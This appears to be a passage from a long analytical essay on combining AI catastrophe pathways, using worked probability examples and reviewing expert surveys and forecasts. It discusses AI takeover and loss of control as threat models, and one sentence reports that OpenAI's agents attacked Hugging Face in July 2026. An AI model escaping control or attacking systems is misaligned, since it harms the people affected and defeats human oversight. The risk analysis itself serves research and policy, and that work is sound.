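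Partly reducing a large risk can also improve the overall chance of survival more than eliminating a smaller one. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 50 percent chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 5 percent. Raising the 10 percent to 25 percent would bring the overall chance to 12.5 percent, while removing the second danger would bring it only to 10 percent. When every risk is 10 percent or less, such effects are small, and adding up the individual improvements closely approximates their combined effect.

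Ord proposes that the world divide its resources among risks in proportion to how much each contributes to the total, if the risks are equally easy to reduce or nobody knows which are easier. *A critique of The Precipice* calls his mathematics of combining risks very solid, but objects that he doesn't prove this rule and that what seems to be its original source states it only as a conjecture. It also criticizes him for barely trying to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce. For example, scientists understand pandemics fairly well but still disagree about how AI could go wrong, so the same amount of money might achieve less against AI.

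The rule also requires the analyst to choose an order for the risks. With risks of 10 and 20 percent, the smaller one gets about a third of the budget in either order. With risks of 10 and 90 percent, it gets either 1 percent or 10 percent, depending on the order. The rule is therefore usable when risks are small, but its results are ambiguous when they are large, even if the analyst ignores tractability.

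### A race as a shared cause

A race between AI developers can make several pathways more likely at once, for example by leading companies to cut safety tests short and keep their best models secret. Ord calls such conditions risk factors, and Grey and Segerie call them risk amplifiers.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an intense race, which would affect two pathways. Once we know whether there is a race, the two pathways are independent.

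| | With a race | Without a race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Power concentration | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| At least one of them | 20.8% | 5.9% | 13.4% |

With a race, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.90 × 0.88, or 79.2 percent, which leaves a risk of 20.8 percent. The same calculation without a race gives a risk of 5.9 percent. Since the two situations are equally likely, the total risk is the average of the two figures, 13.4 percent.

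Preventing the race would reduce the total risk to 5.9 percent, a cut of 7.4 points after rounding. Removing the risk of takeover would leave the 8 percent risk of power concentration, a cut of 5.4 points. Removing the risk of power concentration would leave 6 percent, a cut of 7.4 points. The three cuts add up to 20.2 points, which is more than the total risk of 13.4 percent.

Adding up the risk from each pathway gives too large a total because, as Clarke and Whittlestone pointed out, a takeover that needed a race counts under both headings. A health ministry would make a similar mistake if it divided all deaths into those from smoking, lung cancer and heart disease. Causes and outcomes therefore need separate lists. Analysts can still compare how much each measure would lower the risk, as long as they don't present the results as shares of one total.

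The shared cause barely changes the total risk, which is 13.4 percent, compared with 13.5 percent if the 6 and 8 percent risks are treated as independent. But 13.4 percent is an average of two situations, one with a race and one without. An analyst who learned that a race had begun should raise the estimate for takeover from 6 to 10 percent and the estimate for power concentration from 8 to 12 percent, but might revise only one if the two estimates were made separately.

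The calculation assumes that preventing the race lowers both risks, but whether it does depends on how the race ends. Suppose governments end it by merging all the competing companies into one project, and the chance of power concentration stays at 12 percent because the project has no rivals. Even if the chance of takeover falls to 2 percent, the total is 13.8 percent, slightly higher than before governments acted. An agreement that slowed several independent developers would be more likely to achieve the full reduction in both risks.

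### When harms make one another worse

A race is a cause that comes before several harms. The harms can also affect one another, and a polycrisis is a situation in which such interactions make the whole worse than the sum of its parts. Bales sets out a way in which AI could produce one, in three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several kinds of harm that are natural and useful to consider separately.
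- INTERACTION: Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: The combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales starts by assuming a fairly ordinary world in which no one dominates, change is slow enough for people to respond, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. He initially leaves out most of what makes people fear a sudden takeover and considers whether things could still go badly wrong.

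HARMS is the easiest claim to accept. Bales's examples include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and growing inequality. He concedes that anyone could lengthen such a list artificially, such as by counting each day's disinformation as a separate harm. The important question is whether the harms differ enough to affect one another.

Bales supports INTERACTION with a general argument that some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen. He could instead have gone through the harms in pairs. For example, hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make weapons, and people embittered by inequality might be easier to deceive.

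Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue in different ways that rising inequality leads more people to compete for places in the elite. Those who fail to get in may try to overthrow the elite, with support from others who feel left behind. The resulting conflict makes it harder for the state to do anything else.

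Repeated harms could also exhaust society's resources. During the Covid pandemic, the British health service had little spare capacity at the worst times. A government dealing with frequent cyberattacks and disease outbreaks might have few officials left to regulate AI. People who live through one disaster after another can also become defeatist.

A third danger is that rich people can protect themselves and so may not act. The failure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and violence matters less to someone in a gated community. If rich people hold most of the power, society may do little about harms they hardly notice.

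Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what is happening. Rapid change would make this worse, because even careful people would struggle to stay well informed.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such interactions could matter. Suppose two crises each have a 10 percent chance of happening. Either one alone has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but if both happen, society is overwhelmed and the chance rises to 40 percent. If the crises are independent, the total risk of catastrophe is 1.3 percent, compared with 1 percent if they didn't make each other worse. If they tend to occur together, with a 5 percent chance of both happening, the total is 2.5 percent. Each crisis is still as likely as before, so someone who studied them one at a time would miss the difference.

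Harms can also reinforce each other in a loop. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation disrupts society and increases unemployment, which leaves people more alienated and so more open to disinformation. Bales worries most about loops that weaken slowly or not at all. If each round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total approaches twice the original harm, and at 90 percent it approaches ten times. At 100 percent, the total keeps growing until something breaks the loop.

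Bales acknowledges that CATASTROPHE is the most speculative claim. He describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe: extreme power concentration, a gradual loss of control to interacting AI systems, and AI takeover. He does not offer a new argument for takeover, but thinks it would be easier in a society already in crisis. AI systems that worked for a dictator would start with a lot of power, and people who could no longer agree or organize would struggle to stop them. He mentions that historians sometimes say the Spanish conquered South America more easily than North America because power in South America was concentrated, so they could seize a great deal of it in a single strike.

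All three routes are already on the list of pathways, so an estimate of the total risk shouldn't count polycrisis separately, for the same reason that it shouldn't count a race separately. An analyst can account for polycrisis by raising the probability of each pathway in a world where several other things have gone wrong.

One difficulty with the model is that it seems to predict both weak and strong states. Social conflict weakens governments, but extreme power concentration may need a government strong enough to control everyone. Bales replies that states could weaken in some countries and strengthen in others, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Both are possible, but they make the model hard to test, because its supporters could treat either a weaker or a stronger state as evidence for it.

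Bales compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail, which covers failures plausible enough to prepare for. He does not claim that a polycrisis is likely. Plausibility is a good reason to take his model seriously, but it doesn't provide a probability to include in a total risk estimate.

### When one harm lowers the risk of another

Interactions can also reduce risk. An early and dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI carefully, which could prevent other harms. Bales mentions this possibility, and also that AI might make governments more capable and that a polycrisis might make people more wary of a takeover. He sets these aside because he wants to understand the worst scenarios, where he expects harmful interactions to dominate. That is reasonable for his purpose, but an estimate of total risk has to include both harmful and helpful interactions.

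An analyst combining the pathways has to decide whether an accident makes takeover more or less likely before estimating by how much. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a major AI accident, and a 6 percent chance of takeover if no accident happens. If an accident leads to regulation that halves the later risk to 3 percent, the overall chance of takeover is 5.4 percent. If an accident exhausts regulators and doubles the later risk to 12 percent, the overall chance is 7.2 percent.

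In the hopeful version, preventing every accident would raise the chance of takeover from 5.4 to 6 percent. Cappelen and colleagues' example of the saved city works the same way. The benefit of preventing accidents may therefore be smaller than an estimate based on accidents alone.

### Mapping the whole argument

Several groups have tried to represent all these relationships in one model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes work that grew out of Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The researchers reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built software that links hypotheses about how advanced AI might be developed, how fast it might improve, whether safety research would help, and how control might fail. Users can enter their own probabilities and explore what they imply.

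The model explicitly includes causes that the pathways share. Faster progress, for example, leaves less time to correct a misaligned system and makes it more likely that one project gets far ahead of everyone else. The model's outcomes are points of no return, because the researchers thought a catastrophe could unfold in too many ways to model in detail.

These outcomes fall into two families. In one, a single project or coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and uses it disastrously. In the other, no one gains such an advantage, and control is lost to many AI systems or through competition. The two can't both happen, so their probabilities can be added.

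Removing one family of pathways can reduce the total risk by less than that family contributed, because some of its cases move into another family. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that advanced AI is misaligned and, independently, a 30 percent chance that one project gains a decisive advantage. Misalignment always leads to catastrophe if one project has that advantage, and does so a quarter of the time if none does. The family with a decisive advantage then contributes 12 percent and the family without one contributes 7 percent, for a total of 19 percent. Making a decisive advantage impossible would eliminate the first family but raise the second family's contribution to 10 percent, so the total would fall by 9 percentage points rather than 12.

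The project's researchers acknowledged that their model had limits. It treated many questions as yes-or-no when the truth was probably a matter of degree. It left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which only some AI systems are aligned. It also had no separate outcomes for an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. The model is most useful for finding where two people disagree. If they enter different probabilities and get different totals, they can trace the difference to particular hypotheses.

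### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

In an older method called probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, then estimate how likely each sequence is and how much harm it would do. The method became prominent during the Apollo space program, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences that could damage a reactor's core. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that purely verbal assessments often mix facts with preferences and do not deal systematically with dependencies among risk factors.

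Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned the method into a workbook for assessing general-purpose AI systems. An assessment has five main steps:

1. The assessors look for hazards in the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect.
2. They describe a chain of events from each hazard to a harm and estimate the probability of each link, given the earlier ones.
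3. They place the outcome in one of six bands of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine bands of likelihood.
4. A standard table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.
5. A report card shows the highest risk level in each group of hazards, and the highest overall.

For example, a dangerous capability might have a 50 percent chance of existing. If it exists, there might be a 10 percent chance that someone misuses it, and a 2 percent chance that the misuse causes a disaster. The scenario then has a probability of 0.1 percent.

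The report card uses the highest level of any scenario because averaging would let many minor scenarios hide a serious one. Wisakanto and colleagues also think that a single number conceals how risks differ and interact, so they let assessors group scenarios under six headings, such as failure of critical infrastructure and breakdown of governance. The highest level is a sensible warning, but it doesn't measure the combined risk. Fifty independent scenarios with a 0.1 percent chance each add up to a risk of almost 5 percent, yet the report card would look the same as if there were only one.

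Adding up the scenarios would not give a precise answer either, because the bands are wide. They have to be, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate exact figures. If 18 independent scenarios are all correctly placed in a band of 1 to 10 percent, the probability that at least one occurs could still be anywhere from 17 to 85 percent.

Wisakanto and colleagues consider how hazards combine. In the more thorough versions of their assessment, assessors examine pairs of a system's features, such as a capability and a field of knowledge, for dangers that neither would create alone. There are too many larger combinations to check one by one, so for those, assessors have to rely on threats that someone has already thought of.

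A nuclear engineer can calculate how often a reactor's cooling will fail from the known failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also cause harm in a way its assessors never considered. The workbook assesses only one system at a time, and Wisakanto and colleagues say that researchers still need methods for modeling correlated failures across many AI systems, which are among the biggest influences on a society-wide total.

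They accept that different teams may not reach the same results and that nobody can properly check estimates of events that have never happened. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over a precise answer to a narrower one. This is a good defense of the method as a way to find the worst dangers in a particular system, but a weaker defense of any overall probability derived from it.

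### A formula with an empty space

Sienicki and Sienicki give each of four pathways a score: autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organizational failure and competitive deployment. They then combine the scores in a function they call Φ:

catastrophe score = Φ(misalignment, misuse, organizational failure, competition)

They call Φ a placeholder and don't define it, because defining it would require scores on compatible scales and an account of how the pathways overlap and depend on one another. They don't estimate any probabilities.

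The four pathways can't be treated as independent because they share inputs. AI capability, access to outside systems and the weakness of safeguards affect all four scores, so a change in any of them would tend to move the scores together. Competition is one of the four pathways, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that it may also weaken the safeguards on which the other three depend. Replacing Φ with a simple sum would ignore these connections and repeat the mistake of listing a race and a takeover as if they were separate risks.

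Sienicki and Sienicki also use an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), to show how several changes could combine to raise risk steeply. Here u is a weighted sum of risk factors, and at u = −4 the risk score is about 0.02. Suppose that weaker safeguards and wider access each raise u by 2. Either change alone raises the score to 0.12, but both together raise it to 0.50, far more than the sum of their separate effects. If u starts at 0, where the score is already 0.50, either change raises it to 0.88 and both raise it only to 0.98, which is less than the sum. The combined effect of the same two changes can therefore depend on how high the risk already is. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the curve is only an illustration and that its shape is not based on data.

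The separate formula for existential risk multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that its outcome is permanent. The formula holds whether or not the pathways are independent, but its two factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose a mild catastrophe has an 8 percent chance of happening and becomes permanent 5 percent of the time, a severe one has a 2 percent chance and becomes permanent half the time, and the two never occur together. The existential risk is 1.4 percent, and humanity avoids a permanent outcome in 86 percent of catastrophes. If better safeguards cut the chance of the mild catastrophe to 2 percent, the existential risk falls to 1.1 percent, but humanity avoids a permanent outcome in only about 73 percent of catastrophes. Someone who tracked only that percentage would think the safeguards had made matters worse.

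### Why no total is trusted yet

A complete model of 18 pathways, each of which either happens or doesn't, would need a probability for each of 262,144 combinations. Modelers can reduce that number by assuming a simple structure. If a race were the only thing that connected the pathways, they would need just 37 probabilities: the chance of a race, and the chance of each pathway with and without one. But the estimate of total risk would then depend on the assumption that nothing else connects the pathways, and weak safeguards, a shared model or a polycrisis could also connect them.

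Experience can't settle how large the total risk from AI is. A nuclear engineer can compare predicted failure rates with years of records from many reactors, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 15 percent both expect that a catastrophe probably won't happen, so its absence wouldn't prove either of them wrong. Even people who had predicted smaller incidents well would have little evidence about how often several large ones would coincide.

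Some decisions don't require a trusted total, however. In the race example, suppose the analyst is confident about the chance of a race and of each pathway with and without one, but has no idea how much takeover and power concentration overlap. The total could be anywhere from 8 to 14 percent:

| How the two pathways overlap | Total | Cut from preventing the race | Cut from removing takeover | Cut from removing power concentration |
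|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 8% | 4 points | 0 points | 2 points |
| Independent once we know whether there is a race | 13.4% | 7.4 points | 5.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Not at all | 14% | 8 points | 6 points | 8 points |

Preventing the race does at least as well as either alternative in every row, so the analyst could recommend it without knowing the total, though the recommendation would still depend on what each measure costs and whether it can work. If governments could only halve the chance of a race, from 50 to 25 percent, the cut in the middle row would be 3.7 points, less than from completely removing either of the other two risks.

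## What experts say about which pathway is most likely

Experts do not agree on which pathway is most likely to end in catastrophe. Only a few surveys have compared pathways, and they use different definitions of catastrophe, time horizons and ways of dividing the risk.

### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the explanation:

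- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world.
- Several AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence during training, and humans later lose control to them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- Humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI.
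- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20 percent.

Few of the researchers considered the scenarios about equally likely, although these figures make it look as if they did. Every scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one person, and 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (completely certain).

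The near tie also depends on how the survey divided the risk. The first three scenarios all involve AI systems that humans fail to control, and the median respondent gave them 50 percent in total. If the survey had combined them into one option, it would have ranked far ahead of war and misuse. Power concentration had no option of its own, so respondents worried about it had to put it under misuse or "other".

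Respondents assumed that a catastrophe had happened and estimated each scenario's probability on that assumption, so their answers don't show how likely any scenario is overall. Suppose two researchers both give war 12 percent. If one thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the other 40 percent, their overall estimates for the war scenario are 0.24 and 4.8 percent.

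The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT by more than two years. Even then, 69 percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of how likely the single hostile system scenario was since entering the field, perhaps because they had come to expect some other catastrophe first.

### The Delphi study of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

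For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They first assumed that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and then that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for six of the risks:

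| Risk | Experts in the area | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The estimates near the top are too close to rank firmly. The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, and the one for power centralization from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the possibility that the whole panel is too worried or too relaxed.

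Different people also rated different risks. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3 points higher than power centralization, but the whole gap could exist because the people who rated weapons and cyberattacks tend to give every risk higher scores.

The order changes when the experts assume mitigations. The estimate for competitive dynamics falls by more than half, putting it well behind the others. Power centralization falls least and nearly catches up with the leaders, which now include environmental harm, at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent. One panelist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so the experts may have imagined measures as different as a treaty and a few safety tests.

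All the panelists answered one question about the whole list, choosing the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5 percent. Dangerous capabilities, which had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, tied for fourth at 21.6 percent. This question avoids the problem of different experts rating different risks, but it measures concern, which can reflect how neglected or unjust a risk seems as well as how likely it is.

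The panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record. In the comments on misalignment, for example, some experts argued that AI has no goals of its own, while others thought researchers had already demonstrated its ability to deceive.

### What the experts counted as catastrophic

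Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with experts' estimate of about a 20 percent chance that within five years AI would either become dangerously good at creating weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The full definition, given further down in the article, counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things like privacy and democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the study's data online, experts had to rate severity by the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a financial disaster that killed nobody could count as catastrophic.

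The financial threshold is low for a study of society-wide catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina would have met it, since by Carlsmith's comparison it cost about a sixth of $1 trillion. Ordinary cybercrime might meet it too. Americans and others reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and at that rate losses would exceed $100 billion over five years. AI would not be responsible for all of those losses, and some experts may have considered only single events, though the question wasn't limited to those.

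The catastrophic level also included permanent dictatorship: on the scale for damage to democracy, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" was catastrophic, while an "authoritarian takeover" was only severe. Lock-in was a level of severity that any of the 24 risks could reach, so nobody estimated its probability separately. If disinformation helped a dictator take permanent control of the world, experts could have counted the result under disinformation, power centralization or both. Saeri and colleagues admit that the same level may not be equally bad across types of harm, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

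Setting a low threshold for catastrophe can reverse the ranking of pathways. As an invented example, suppose cyberattacks have a 20 percent chance of costing at least $100 billion and a 0.1 percent chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, while an attempted AI takeover has a 4 percent chance of costing that much and a 2 percent chance of ending in an existential catastrophe. Cyberattacks would then be five times as likely as a takeover attempt to count as catastrophic in the Delphi sense, but the takeover attempt would be 20 times as likely to be existential.

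Axios also wrongly presented the five risks as those with the highest chances of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues chose them because they had the highest average severity across all levels of harm. Misalignment isn't among the five, although its chance of catastrophe is 17 percent, higher than the 12.8 percent for false information, which is among them.

### Why the categories are not pathways

Two of the risks near the top of the Delphi list, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities, are better described as causes. Competitive dynamics means a race between developers. Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, and the definition includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions. An AI takeover would almost certainly involve these capabilities, and so would many kinds of misuse.

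Saeri and colleagues classify a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if a human has to use the AI to cause it, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. They concede that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly fall under both. The two highest figures on the list may therefore cover many of the same disasters.

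The other categories match the pathways only in part:

- Misalignment is the closest to AI takeover, but it also covers systems that merely act against their users' wishes.
- Power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high rating without expecting anyone to gain unchecked power.
- Gradual disempowerment resembles the category "loss of human agency and autonomy", though that also covers individuals who let AI make too many of their personal decisions.
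- War between states has no category of its own. An expert could put it under weapons or under competitive dynamics.

A panel from another profession might have wanted a separate category for war. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security experts, the most urgent concerns included integrating AI with nuclear systems.

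The figures also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. They warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. The chance of at least one can't be lower than the 21.5 percent for the most likely single risk, but nobody can tell from these estimates how much higher it is.

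Vasco Grilo raised another difficulty in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post by Slattery (2026), one of the study's researchers. He asked how much the estimates would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If they would hardly change, AI may have become part of existing dangers without making the world more dangerous.

### What forecasters expect

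The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) partly answers Grilo's question. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). It asked about catastrophes, both from AI and from any cause, that kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

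If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert expects a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and 15 percent from any cause. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, and about 30 percent if progress is slow. Some forecasters gave AI a large share because they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which it played no part. Others thought that dangers unrelated to AI remained substantial. The share therefore depends partly on how much AI must contribute before a forecaster counts it as the cause.

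The institute did not divide this 10 percent among pathways, but it did ask what would cause a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They named transportation accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

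The Delphi study gives nearly the opposite impression, with weapons and cyberattacks near the top. Part of the difference is that it put cyberattacks and weapons in one category, while the institute separated them. The threshold also matters, because a faulty power grid can easily kill 50 people but is unlikely to kill 800 million, for the same reasons that accidents are less likely than takeovers to be permanent.

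In the institute's figures, probability also falls steeply as the threshold rises. The median expert gives a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 a 1 percent chance if AI progress is slow and a 5 percent chance if it is rapid, compared with 62 percent for the smaller event. The pathways may rank differently at the higher threshold, because there is little reason to expect them all to become less likely by the same factor.

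The question closest to power concentration was about dictatorship. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040. That estimate includes cases where elected leaders slowly dismantle democracy without much help from AI, and the change doesn't have to be permanent. Comparing it with the 5 percent estimate for mass death therefore doesn't show that dictatorship is five times as likely a catastrophe.

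### Two panels that are hard to reconcile

The Delphi experts seem considerably more worried than the institute's. The institute's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 at 62 percent. If one does happen by then, they see a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies roughly a 16 percent chance of any such event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5 percent to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone over about the same period, even though its threshold for deaths was 1 million.

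Several differences could explain this. The Delphi study counted harms such as total surveillance, which the institute's question left out. The Delphi study also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull well above the median. In the 2020 survey, for example, the averages for each scenario were between 15 and 18 percent, while the medians were between 10 and 12.5 percent. Finally, the Delphi panelists rated only risks in their own fields, and people may choose a field because its dangers worry them.

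Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists specialize in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. They note that their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but this is a loose check, since estimates of 20 percent and 3 percent would count as agreeing. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths gave estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

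Forecasters' numbers can also be misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early report from the same panel after a critic pointed out an error. The question had asked people to predict how others would later judge AI's progress, rather than what they themselves expected to happen.

Both panels also answered before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some experts may since have raised their estimates for AI systems that escape control, and others may have concluded that such incidents will lead to better safeguards.

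### Individual estimates and priorities

Lists of famous people's estimates are no better for comparing pathways. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a list in which Paul Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton each put the risk of extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence at 50 percent, and Amodei puts it at 10 to 25 percent. But Amodei's figure was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization, including harm by people, organizations and states as well as by the AI itself. His estimate for loss of control alone would have to be lower, but the list doesn't show how much lower.

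Some experts think the usual focus on loss of control is a mistake. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts about the top misconception in this area, one answered that people expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI when the danger is "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another was more concerned about unethical corporations. These are selected comments, so they don't show how common such views are.

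In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered a survey about priorities. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause, was 25 percent. Forty-three wanted their community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The group leaned very slightly toward less effort on misaligned AI takeover, mainly because of respondents who expected AI capable of automating most jobs to arrive after 2032.

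The question was about where additional effort would help, so the answers don't show that respondents considered a human takeover more likely than an AI takeover. Someone can think that AI takeover is the larger risk and still believe that it already gets enough attention. One respondent said that their answers reflected which problems were most neglected. A critic also objected that widely read memos circulated before the event had promoted the issue of human takeover. The organizers replied that attendees' own votes had made many of those memos prominent.

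### Whether any ranking survives

| Survey | Question | Horizon | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | If AI caused a catastrophe, which scenario was it? | None | Existential catastrophe | 10–12.5% for each of five scenarios, 20% for "other" |
| Saeri and colleagues | How much harm will each risk cause? | 2025–2030 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | Dangerous capabilities 21.5%, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, power centralization 18.0%, misalignment about 17%, competitive dynamics 16.6% |
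| Forecasting Research Institute | Will AI cause a global catastrophe? | To 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress, not divided by pathway |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Will AI cause a major harm event, and how? | To 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62%, most often from infrastructure errors or cyberattacks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | How many large economies will be authoritarian if AI progress is rapid? | 2040 | At least four of the top ten | About 25% |
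| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Which risks need more resources? | None | None | Most want more effort on human takeover |

These differences rule out a complete ranking of the pathways. Only the 2020 survey asked about existential catastrophe and divided it by pathway, and its scenarios, which left out power concentration, came out nearly tied. The Delphi study has the most detailed figures, but they are for a much milder kind of catastrophe, and its categories overlap.

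Some narrower conclusions are better supported. For disasters in the next few years that cost $100 billion or kill dozens of people, cyberattacks are a leading concern in both the Delphi study and the institute's forecasts, even though their categories differ. Power concentration was not an option in the 2020 survey but was near the top of the Delphi list and the summit's priorities in 2026, so experts now take it much more seriously than the earlier survey would suggest. No survey puts one pathway so far ahead that an analyst could safely ignore the others.

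The near ties don't show that the pathways are equally likely. If half of a panel gave AI takeover 20 percent and power concentration 2 percent, and the other half gave the reverse, both risks would average 11 percent, even though every panelist thought one was ten times as likely as the other. The 2020 answers were divided in much this way, and the Delphi panelists disagreed most about several of the risks at the top of their list.

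To establish how experts rank the pathways by likelihood, a survey would have to ask the same people about every pathway, using the same outcome, such as permanent disempowerment, and the same deadline. It would need a rule for mixed cases, so that a coup whose leader loses control of the AI is counted only once. It would also have to ask for the total risk, since a pathway's share could rise only because experts had become less worried about the others.

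## Whether any one pathway should be treated as central

People who call one pathway central may mean that it is the most probable, that it has the largest expected loss, that it comes earliest in the causal chain, or that additional effort would help most there. A pathway can rank first in one sense and last in another, so researchers who agree on every fact can still disagree about which pathway is central.

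### Four meanings of "central"

Expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how much would be lost. A cause lies upstream of a pathway if it makes that pathway more likely. The value of the next unit of effort depends on how hard the problem is and how many people already work on it. In this invented example, the loss is a share of everything valuable that the future could contain:

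| | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Cut in expected loss from one more grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken values become permanent | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.05 points |
| Power concentration | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 0.3 points |
| AI takeover | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | 0.1 points |

Mistaken values are the most probable of the three pathways and have the smallest expected loss. Takeover has the largest expected loss, but one more grant would do the most good if it went to preventing power concentration, perhaps because few people work on it. A race between developers isn't in the table because it isn't itself a catastrophe, though it could lead to both takeover and power concentration.

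Expert surveys mostly measure how likely or concerning respondents find each pathway, and they don't reliably rank the pathways on either measure. The case for treating any one pathway as central therefore rests on arguments.

### The case for takeover

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments soon respond aggressively. The case for treating takeover as the central pathway has five premises, and each is open to challenge.

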